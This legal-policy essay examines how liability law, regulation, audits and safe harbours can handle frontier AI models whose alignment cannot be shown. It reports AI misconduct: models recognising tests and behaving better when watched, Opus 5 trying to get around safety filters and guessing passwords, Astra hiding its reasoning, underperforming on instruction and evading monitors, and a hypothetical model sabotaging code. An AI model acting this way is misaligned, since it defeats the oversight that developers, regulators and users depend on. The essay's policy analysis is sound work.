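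Courts may have to decide whether the defence covers a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular product. An English judge ruled that it did not in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), when EU law still applied in Britain. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not reliably tell which. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Researchers likewise know that a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a given model will. If EU courts follow the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability by proving that no test would have exposed the problem in its own model.

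## What can these standards require when no one can show that a model is aligned?

The English blood case involved a known danger that nobody could detect in a particular product. That problem affects reasonable care, unreasonable risk and the state of the art as much as it affects product liability. A court or regulator may have to judge a developer's precautions when neither side can show how the model behaves outside a test.

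### How well can developers test for alignment?

Developers look for misalignment mainly by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does, and by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Automated monitors, usually other AI models, do most of the reading.

Both methods work less well if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they believed it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In an experimental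 training run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

If a model recognises some of its tests, the results are only slightly weaker evidence of safety, provided the testers know which tests to discard and the others resemble real use. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, for example, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.1%, which is three divided by the number of tests. At that rate, a model that acts ten million times a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. If the model recognised 20.6% of the tests and the testers discard those, the remaining 2,382 still support a limit of about 0.13%. The evidence is much weaker if the model recognises tests without saying so, or if it mostly recognises the ones in which it could do the most damage.

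Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic described rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models had.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Opus 5 showed elevated awareness of being tested. To make its tests harder to recognise, Anthropic used its own code and real working sessions that would have given a model good opportunities to undermine safety work. It thought test awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

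Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 while its staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. After being accidentally logged out of a service, one early version tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic attributed these attempts to the model's eagerness to finish its tasks rather than to goals of its own. Figures from real work avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they include only what the monitoring detected.

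OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports mixed results. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, OpenAI flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage.

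The testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so these results measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. The drop in flags is harder to interpret, because monitors may flag a model less often when its written reasoning is less incriminating, even if it behaves no better. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the company can say how large it is.

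The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that were each assigned to fix one known failure, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, by proposing new training methods and data. According to Anthropic, the agents improved the relevant scores for all ten failures without making the model less capable. On deception they closed 85% of the "safety gap", while human researchers closed 20%. The fixes also worked in tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

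In a further experiment, an agent trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's alignment scores. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the researchers measured only those ten failures, so the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. The method needs a test that detects the failure, and such a test is missing for a model that behaves well because it recognises tests.

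*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text and that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. The critic also points out that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, so they may share its assumptions. The critic accepts that none of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe, only that some verdicts are "more confident than the methods warrant". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, likewise warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

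The evidence does not show that current frontier models are dangerously misaligned, and several measures suggest that alignment is improving. But it does not establish how a model would behave in rare, high-stakes situations when it believes nobody is checking, and those situations matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Technique, remaining risk and conduct

A legal standard can be based on the techniques a developer used, the risk that remains, or how the developer behaved. Some laws combine these approaches, but each approach has a different problem when nobody can show that a model is aligned.

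| What the law examines | Example | Problem when alignment can't be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The Code's duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations | A developer can comply and still not know how dangerous its model is |
| Remaining risk | SB 1047's ban on release at unreasonable risk | The developer may be unable to show that the risk is low, and the state unable to show that it is high |
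| Conduct | Reasonable care in negligence law | A court must decide how a prudent developer acts without knowing the risk |

Even the best available test may reveal very little. Anthropic used to give its models difficult AI research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It now relies mostly on its staff's experience that the model can't replace them, and on measures of how fast its research is progressing. A law that required the old tasks would have become easy to obey and nearly useless.

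The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires evaluations to have "external validity", which means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A strict version of this requirement might be impossible to meet for a model that recognises tests. But the Code lets a provider show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A provider could write, "The model recognised some of these tests, and we don't know how many." That would be honest and useful to a regulator, but it wouldn't make the results more reliable.

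Developers can also choose designs that make the best available tests less informative. Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

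Before release, the Code requires a provider to give the AI Office information about changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as a less readable chain of thought. But it doesn't expressly forbid these changes, so a provider could run state-of-the-art monitoring on a model it had made harder to monitor. An industry standard of the kind Kokotajlo wants would help because it would apply to the model's design, before the monitoring became uninformative. It would also give courts a custom for judging companies that depart from it.

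The public cares most about the remaining risk, but developers can't measure it well. Their best evidence is comparative. OpenAI can show that Astra did better than Sol on a set of tests, but the question under a law on unreasonable risk is whether Astra is safe enough, and a model can be better than its predecessor and still be too dangerous. Anthropic does answer that question with its rating of "very low", but the rating is a judgement without a number. If a critic thought it should be "moderate", no existing experiment could settle the disagreement.

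Evidence about capability can sometimes show that a model is safe enough, because a model too weak to do serious harm is safe enough even if it is misaligned. Capability tests are also easier to interpret than alignment tests, although a model that deliberately underperforms can make both unreliable. The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm fails for the most capable models. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

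Reasonable care, which judges conduct, is easier to apply under uncertainty because people have always had to act without knowing the risks exactly. A captain who doesn't slow down in fog can be called careless without proof that there was a ship ahead.

A developer can take precautions against a misaligned model without solving alignment. Anthropic describes the danger from misaligned models as arising when people rely heavily on a system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. A developer may not be able to tell whether its model has hidden goals, but it decides how much staff rely on the model and what the model can access. It could, for instance, block the model's access to the code that controls the model's monitors, or require two people to approve certain changes. A court can judge whether the developer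 took such steps without deciding whether the model was aligned.

The work on automated researchers makes this test stricter for known failures. If an agent can greatly reduce a model's tendency to deceive users in a few hours, a developer that measured the tendency and did nothing about it will have little excuse. For failures that nobody can measure yet, reasonable care has to mean limiting the damage they could do, looking for ways to measure them, or waiting.

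Waiting can be reasonable when a developer knows what it is waiting for, and OpenAI's preparation of Astra is a good example. The company required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra or cyber models and kept a significant number of projects paused until they met the new requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A developer that stopped for six months and ran no new tests would know little more at the end. A court should ask what the developer, or the rest of the field, could have learned during the delay, and whether a limited release could have provided the same information more safely.

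The weakness of a conduct standard is that a careful developer can still release a dangerous model. If a model still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing mass casualties after every precaution a prudent developer would take, most people would want the law to stop its release. A conduct standard can stop it only if judges are willing to hold that a prudent developer wouldn't release the model.

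### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence is poor, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. SB 1047 had no special rule on the burden of proof, so under the ordinary rule for civil cases, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a violation was more likely than not.

The Attorney General would not have had to prove that the model was misaligned. The bill banned release at an unreasonable risk, and a modest chance of misalignment can be an unreasonable risk if the consequences are terrible. Suppose the state's experts persuaded the court that there was a 5% chance that a model would sabotage critical infrastructure. The model would probably be harmless, but releasing it would still be hard to defend. The state would have had difficulty supporting the 5% estimate, however, since the developer's experts might have said 0.001%. If the judge found both estimates equally plausible,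 the claim could have failed.

The state would have had to prove less to get a temporary order before trial. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a law expressly provides for injunctions and a public authority shows a reasonable probability of winning, courts presume that the threatened harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General might have been able to delay a release with evidence too weak to win at trial. Because the industry moves so fast, even a few months' delay could have been decisive.

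Putting the burden of proof on the state can also reward developers for testing less, because fewer tests leave the Attorney General with less evidence. The bill guarded against this by requiring developers to test and keep records. Even if a developer's failure to look for sabotage had made it hard to sue over the risk itself, the Attorney General could easily have sued over the missing tests.

The Code treats gaps in the evidence as a reason for caution, whereas in an American civil case they usually help the defendant. A provider that can't decide whether its model's risks are acceptable has to stop or add safeguards, and one that goes ahead has to justify its decision to the AI Office. In the recitals, signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed from the available data.

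Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a justification might look like. In its argument about sabotage, the company first gives reasons to expect little misalignment, such as its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. It then presents the results of alignment assessments. None of this proves that a model is aligned, but a regulator can question each claim. For example, experience with earlier models is weaker evidence if the new model is much better at controlling its chain of thought.

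The Code and SB 1047 differ less in enforcement than in their wording, because the Commission still has to prove an infringement before it can fine anyone. But it could prove one by showing that the provider's justification ignored test awareness or left out the safety margin, without having to show how dangerous the model was. That is much more practical to prove, which is the main advantage of making the developer explain itself first.

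### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a large Californian company has trained a new coding model with more than 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model in America and Europe and use it to write code for training the company's next model. In 3,000 test scenarios where the new model could sabotage a project, it never does. In 8% of them, its chain of thought mentions that the scenario may be a test. Researchers examining its internal activity suspect that it also recognises some tests without mentioning it there.

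The testers then check the monitors by telling the model to attempt sabotage. The monitors catch 85% of the attempts. Two rivals have recently released models with similar results. The company's safety team wants eight more weeks to build tests that are harder to recognise, but its managers want to release the model now.

| Instrument | Could the company release now? | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
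| SB 1047, had it become law | Probably | Proof by the Attorney General that the risk is unreasonable, or that the company was careless |
| SB 53 | Yes, unless its framework forbids it | The company's own promises |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it determines that the risk is acceptable | Its own criteria, applied with a safety margin |
| Negligence law | Yes, but it might have to pay for any harm | Usually nothing before someone is hurt |

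Under SB 1047, the company would have had a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, because it tested thoroughly, checked its monitors and matched its rivals. The Attorney General would have replied that the safety team had proposed a specific way to fill a known gap, and that eight weeks was a short delay. That reply would be persuasive if the model were going to have access to power grids or hospital systems, but weaker if the company planned to give the model little access at first and build the new tests in the meantime.

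The ban on unreasonable risk would probably have covered the plan to let the model write training code, because training a successor would not obviously count as "exclusively related to" training or evaluating the first model. The Attorney General would have had to build a case from clean tests and monitors that miss 15% of deliberate sabotage. Those misses show a weakness in the monitors, but they don't show that the model would exploit it without being told to, so a court would probably have allowed the release.

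Still, the company would have left a useful record. An honest officer would have mentioned both the recognised tests and the missed sabotage in the annual compliance statement. The company also had to take reasonable care to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it, as far as reasonably possible, which would have helped investigators if sabotage had turned up later.

Under SB 53, the result depends on the company's framework. If the company promises only to "consider" test awareness and the monitors' performance, it may release the model as soon as it has considered them. If it promises that no model will write training code until monitors catch 95% of test sabotage, it must improve the monitors or keep the model from writing that code. It could also amend the framework, but would then have to explain publicly why 85% was enough.

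If the company says "We found no sabotage in 3,000 tests" without mentioning that the model recognised some of the tests, the statement is true but could mislead readers. Saying "Our model is aligned" would be riskier, because the executives have seen evidence that their tests can't establish this. A reasonable statement might be, "We found no sabotage, but the model sometimes recognised our tests and our monitors missed some attempts." SB 53 would permit the same release after that statement. The disclosure would better inform the public about the risk, but it could protect them only if customers or employees reacted.

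The Code requires the company to compare its results with its own risk tiers and add a safety margin. The margin should be generous here because the model recognised some tests and the monitors missed some sabotage. If the company's criteria accept this capability only with monitors that nearly always work, it can't use the model for training code yet. Looser criteria might let it proceed, though the AI Office could challenge them.

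The most natural outcome under the Code is a partial release. The company could sell the model with restricted permissions while keeping it away from training code until the eight weeks of testing are over. After release, the Code still requires a provider to update its report if new methods materially improve the state of the art in evaluation and cast serious doubt on its justification. If an academic group published a better sabotage test in month three, the provider couldn't simply rely on its original 3,000.

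Negligence law influences the company's decision only through the threat of a later lawsuit. Suppose that four months later the model inserts a flaw into a customer's payment software, the monitors miss it, and the customer loses money. If neither the limits on claims for purely financial loss nor the customer's contract blocks the claim, a jury will see the safety team's request for eight weeks and the results on the monitors. The customer only has to show that the company knew the monitors missed some sabotage and failed to take a sensible precaution, such as requiring human review of changes to payment code. It doesn't have to prove that the model was misaligned in any deep sense.

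The customer would also have to prove causation. Human review might well have caught the flaw, but it would be much harder to show that eight more weeks of testing would have revealed it, because nobody knows whether the new tests would have worked. A plaintiff will therefore do better to criticise how the company used the model than its failure to learn more about the model.

Suppose the company wants to publish the model's weights instead. Its monitors would no longer protect anyone, and it couldn't withdraw the model if better tests revealed a problem. Under SB 1047 and the Code, the case for waiting eight weeks would be much stronger, and a jury would probably agree. SB 53 would still permit the release unless the company's framework treated published weights differently.

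None of the four standards would require the company to prove that its model is aligned, and all of them could permit a cautious release. The Code would put the most pressure on the company to solve or contain the problem before release, if its own criteria were strict enough.

### Do the standards demand too much or too little?

Some critics think that standards like these amount to a ban. They argue that developers who can't show that a model is aligned can't show that its risk is reasonable or acceptable either, so an honest company would never release anything. The Caltech researchers made a version of this argument when they called the confidence SB 1047 required "virtually impossible".

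The texts don't require proof that a model is aligned. Even SB 1047's stricter draft disclaimed any requirement of full or practical certainty, and the Code accepts qualitative estimates. Developers also evidently don't regard the EU's rules as a ban. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, while openly reporting that the model had become harder to monitor.

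The critics' objection is stronger for the most powerful models, which could do enormous damage. Their developers can't rely on weak capabilities to keep the risk low. If they also can't limit what a model can access without making it useless, only good evidence of alignment would make the risk acceptable, and that evidence doesn't exist. A strict regulator would have to forbid that use for now. Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, likewise, a reactor got no licence if a necessary precaution was impossible. It is fair to call this a ban, but it would cover only certain uses of certain models and last only until someone found a way to make those uses safe.

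Others worry that the standards approve inadequate methods. A developer can run the best available tests, learn little from them, and still tell a judge that it met the state of the art. The LessWrong critique of Opus 4.8's system card supports this worry, because a careful and candid report can still reach conclusions that its methods don't justify. Companies also have less reason to pay for better methods once a legal document treats the current ones as sufficient.

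The inability to show that a model is aligned is a serious problem for a law that examines only technique. It is less serious when the law also examines the remaining risk, as both SB 1047 and the Code do. American judges can also hold a whole industry careless, as in the case of the tugs without radios, but the judge in that case could point to a device that worked. If no laboratory has a reliable test for hidden misalignment, a court can't fault a developer for not using one. It can only hold that the developer should have limited the model's access or withheld the model, and judges may be reluctant to say that about a product that millions of people want.

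Defenders of open-ended standards reply that the law will become stricter as knowledge grows, without legislators having to amend it. This has already begun for known failures, if automated researchers can fix them as cheaply as Chen and colleagues suggest. A level of deception that was excusable in 2024, because nobody knew how to reduce it, may count as careless in 2027.

But a standard that follows what developers know can also weaken when they know less. OpenAI could read Sol's reasoning more reliably than Astra's. If models become harder to monitor faster than researchers invent new ways to check them, the best available methods will reveal less each year, yet a developer that uses them will still meet the state of the art. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's chain of thought. The law could encourage this by treating a loss of visibility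 as a risk in itself. A company that chose a design that made a model's reasoning harder to read would then have to compensate with tighter limits on what the model can do.

Adaptation also takes time, and some mistakes can't be reversed by the time they are discovered. If a new test shows that a model on the developer's own servers is dangerous, the developer can withdraw it the same day. It can't withdraw published weights, or undo sabotage that a model has already carried out on its successor. A prudent developer would therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights or using a model to help build its successor than before an ordinary release, and a court could require that under the existing wording of all these standards except SB 53.

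## Could standards, audits, safe harbours or strict liability settle the uncertainty?

A developer today can't reliably tell from the legal standards of reasonable care, unreasonable risk or state of the art whether its testing is adequate. Technical standards, audits and safe harbours might give it an answer before it releases a model. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm its model does, however good its testing was, so a court would not need to decide whether the testing was adequate.

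### Technical standards

Experts at a standards body agree on a method and publish it, and the law can then refer to it. In the EU, complying with an official standard creates a presumption of conformity, and American courts treat compliance with a published standard as evidence of care. The best argument for standards is that a company would know before release which tests to run, and a judge could check whether it had run them without choosing between rival experts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) records that TechNet, a trade association, urged California to build on the work of international and American standards bodies. TechNet pointed out that the state's air-quality and motor-vehicle agencies had already done so.

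These bodies have produced little that would help a court judge a frontier model. NIST added a generative AI profile to its Risk Management Framework in July 2024 and issued a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful foundation models in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers work out how criminals might misuse a model, then measure and manage the risk before release, but it sets no threshold for unacceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company can be certified for sound procedures regardless of what its models can do. CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk systems such as hiring software, and appear to have published no standard for evaluating frontier models.

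Part of the explanation is that standards take years to develop, while a frontier model may lead the field for only a few months. In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that established bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The Chamber was praising these bodies and arguing against giving the job to a commission of seven people.

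Nobody has validated the most important tests, but a standards body can still standardise how developers report their results. It could require every developer to state how many tests it ran, how long experts spent trying to bring out the model's abilities, and how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. This would make companies' reports comparable, even if the tests were poor.

A standard with a pass mark needs a test whose error rate is known. Engineers can standardise thermometers because they can check each one against melting ice. Researchers testing for hidden misalignment have a partial substitute for that check, which is to deliberately train models to misbehave and see whether the test catches them. If it catches 18 of 20 models trained to sabotage, its designers learn something about how well it detects models of that kind, but they still don't know how well it would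 detect a model that had become misaligned by accident.

A standards body that published a pass mark too early could make matters worse, because a company that met it would have official-looking evidence of care and less reason to look for other risks. In 2024 Anthropic favoured experimenting with outside testing first, because it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. A standards body could probably write usable tests of hacking skill now, but for loss of control it would have to rely mostly on reporting rules and limits on what a model can access.

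### What Illinois's auditors must check

Under SB 53, nobody outside a company routinely checks whether it follows its own safety framework. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits, but the enacted text doesn't. The best argument for audits is that without them, the Attorney General may learn of a violation only from a leak or a disaster.

Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL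 SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks. In it, the auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

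The auditor judges whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. If a developer promises that its filters will block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, and the auditor finds that they block 97%, that is probably a material deviation. If another developer promises only that its chief executive will read the test results before release, the auditor confirms that she read them and writes a clean report, even if the results were alarming. Audits make precise promises riskier, which adds to the incentive to write vague frameworks.

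Two of the auditor's tasks relate more directly to safety. The section on frameworks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with it has to compare the company's public claims with its evidence. An auditor assessing internal controls could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch. But neither task lets the auditor fail a company because its safeguards are too weak, if the company has described them honestly.

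The main weakness of audits is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but trade associations opposing a Californian auditing bill in 2025 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without comprehensive standards for procedure or professional conduct. The associations had an interest in saying so, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed California's auditing laws, made the related point to CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

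Auditors may also lack independence. Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

Other proposals would let outsiders judge adequacy. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. Anthropic has proposed that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagrees with the company's overall risk assessment.

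| Text | Status | What the outsider judges |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Compliance, including with the developer's own framework, and internal controls |
| California SB 813, June 2026 draft | Superseded | Whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum and keeps risk at an appropriate level |
| California SB 813 as enacted | Law; voluntary | Risks, using methods that the verifier proposes |
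| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Compliance, and whether the framework and risk mitigation are adequate |
| Anthropic's proposal | Company proposal, June 2026 | Whether the developer's risk report is rigorous and its conclusions are right |

Audits would be much more useful if auditors judged whether a developer's framework is adequate, but this would not remove the uncertainty. An auditor would face nearly the same question as a jury deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The auditor would understand the technology better than the jury and could answer before anyone was hurt, but two competent auditors could still disagree about how much danger is tolerable.

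### California's voluntary verifiers

For a time, SB 813 looked likely to give California a standard for adequacy. The June 2026 draft would have created a state commission to write a "minimum compliance standard", covering what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard", identifying systems that substantially exceeded that minimum, incorporated emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Among other things, the commission would have had to include criteria for whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, foreseeable misuse and the severity and likelihood of harm. These criteria resemble the question of unreasonable risk in SB 1047, although SB 813 would not have banned the release of a system that failed to meet them.

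TechNet objected that a Californian definition of exceeding the minimum would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not make clear whether the standards were advisory or de facto regulation. Supporters thought that a standing commission, unlike a statute, could keep standards current.

The legislature dropped the commission and both kinds of standard before passing the bill on 30 August. Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. The text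 does not contain the phrase "advanced safety standard".

An applicant to become a verifier must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's independence, staff expertise and management of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their work or fall below appropriate standards. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, provided they don't depend on the result.

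SB 813 does not require developers to use a verifier. The law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating a model in California, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. It must also report the groups' findings to the legislature, and a future legislature could turn them into a requirement.

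AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to its official digest, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if a relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

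The two laws should make it easier to distinguish serious auditors from firms that merely sell certification, which was necessary before audits could sensibly be required. They don't give developers or auditors a standard for how safe a model has to be. OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

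### Did SB 813's safe harbour survive?

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. SB 813 began as one. Its March 2025 draft would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer and the businesses that used it would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

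The case for this is that a developer would know before release that it had done enough, and would have a strong reason to let outsiders examine its models without the state forcing it to. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because independent experts could update safety requirements more quickly than a traditional agency. The certifiers had to look for "heightened care", so a good certifier might have demanded more than a jury would.

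The bill did little to ensure the quality of certifiers. Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned that certifiers competing for customers would have an incentive to lower their standards, creating a "race to the bottom". Each applicant would have audited its own independence from the industry. The Attorney General could not have changed an applicant's plan. Three advocacy groups read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier even if none was fit. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified.

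Staff also pointed out that a company with immunity has less reason to keep looking for dangers. A business using a certified model might even avoid investigating a suspected defect so that nobody could later show it had caused harm intentionally. The advocacy groups imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane. If a certifier had approved the system, the developer would have escaped liability even if the Attorney General was already trying to remove the certifier.

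The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the most persuasive objection to SB 813's safe harbour. Courts can already treat a certifier's standards as evidence of what care requires if those standards are good, and victims should not lose their claims if they are poor. A safe harbour therefore changes the outcome mainly when the certifier has demanded too little or a jury would have made a mistake. Developers have some reason to worry about mistaken juries, since the evidence is difficult, but SB 813 would have protected them at the victim's expense.

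In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A claimant could have overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Claimants in ordinary negligence cases already have to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption, as worded, would have given developers very little protection that they didn't already have.

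By January 2026 the bill had become a plan for a standards commission (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026), and the June draft contained no presumption. An Assembly committee then added a clause on evidence, which remains in the enacted law. Under this clause, an audit that followed a standard "identified under" the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it does not decide the case.

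Neither the defence nor the presumption survived. The remaining clause mostly restates what courts do with industry standards, and it doesn't specify which side the audit helps. A clean audit would support the developer, while one that found serious problems would help the claimant, especially if the developer had ignored it. The clause also leaves unclear which standards count as "identified" now that no commission will publish any. A developer could argue that any existing standard the agency identifies while writing its criteria qualifies.

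Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, proposed a safe harbour that needed no certifier. As introduced, it would free a developer from liability for critical harm, which includes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. The developer would lose this protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company could therefore promise a single afternoon of testing, carry it out, and avoid liability for a mass poisoning caused by its carelessness. The bill also offered a better route, which let a developer with a suitable protocol qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for frontier models. SB 315, by contrast, leaves all existing duties and remedies in place.

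### Strict liability and uninsurable risk

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes extending it to advanced AI.

Weil thinks negligence law would often fail because a claimant must identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and courts seldom find a company negligent just for carrying on its business. Under strict liability, the jury need not consider whether the developer breached a duty of care. The developer decides how much testing to do, using everything its staff know, and pays damages if it gets that wrong.

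Strict liability would also remove one of the worst problems with causation. The family of someone killed in an attack would have to show only that the model caused the death, not that more testing would probably have prevented it.

Compensation alone can't deter a company from risking a disaster it couldn't pay for. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it has a financial reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its actual size. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages reflecting the disaster that didn't happen.

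Suppose a release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which no company could be made to pay in full. The expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose the release also carries a one-in-ten chance of a minor accident that reveals the same danger. Punitive damages of $10 billion after the minor accident would make the company account for the expected loss from the catastrophe, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $1 billion.

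This calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. If the jury put it at one in 100, the same method would produce an award of $1 trillion. Strict liability removes the need to estimate that probability when deciding breach, but Weil's punitive damages require the estimate when the court sets the award.

Such awards would also face obstacles in American law. California normally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the legislature would have to change the rule. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's award would be 200 times that.

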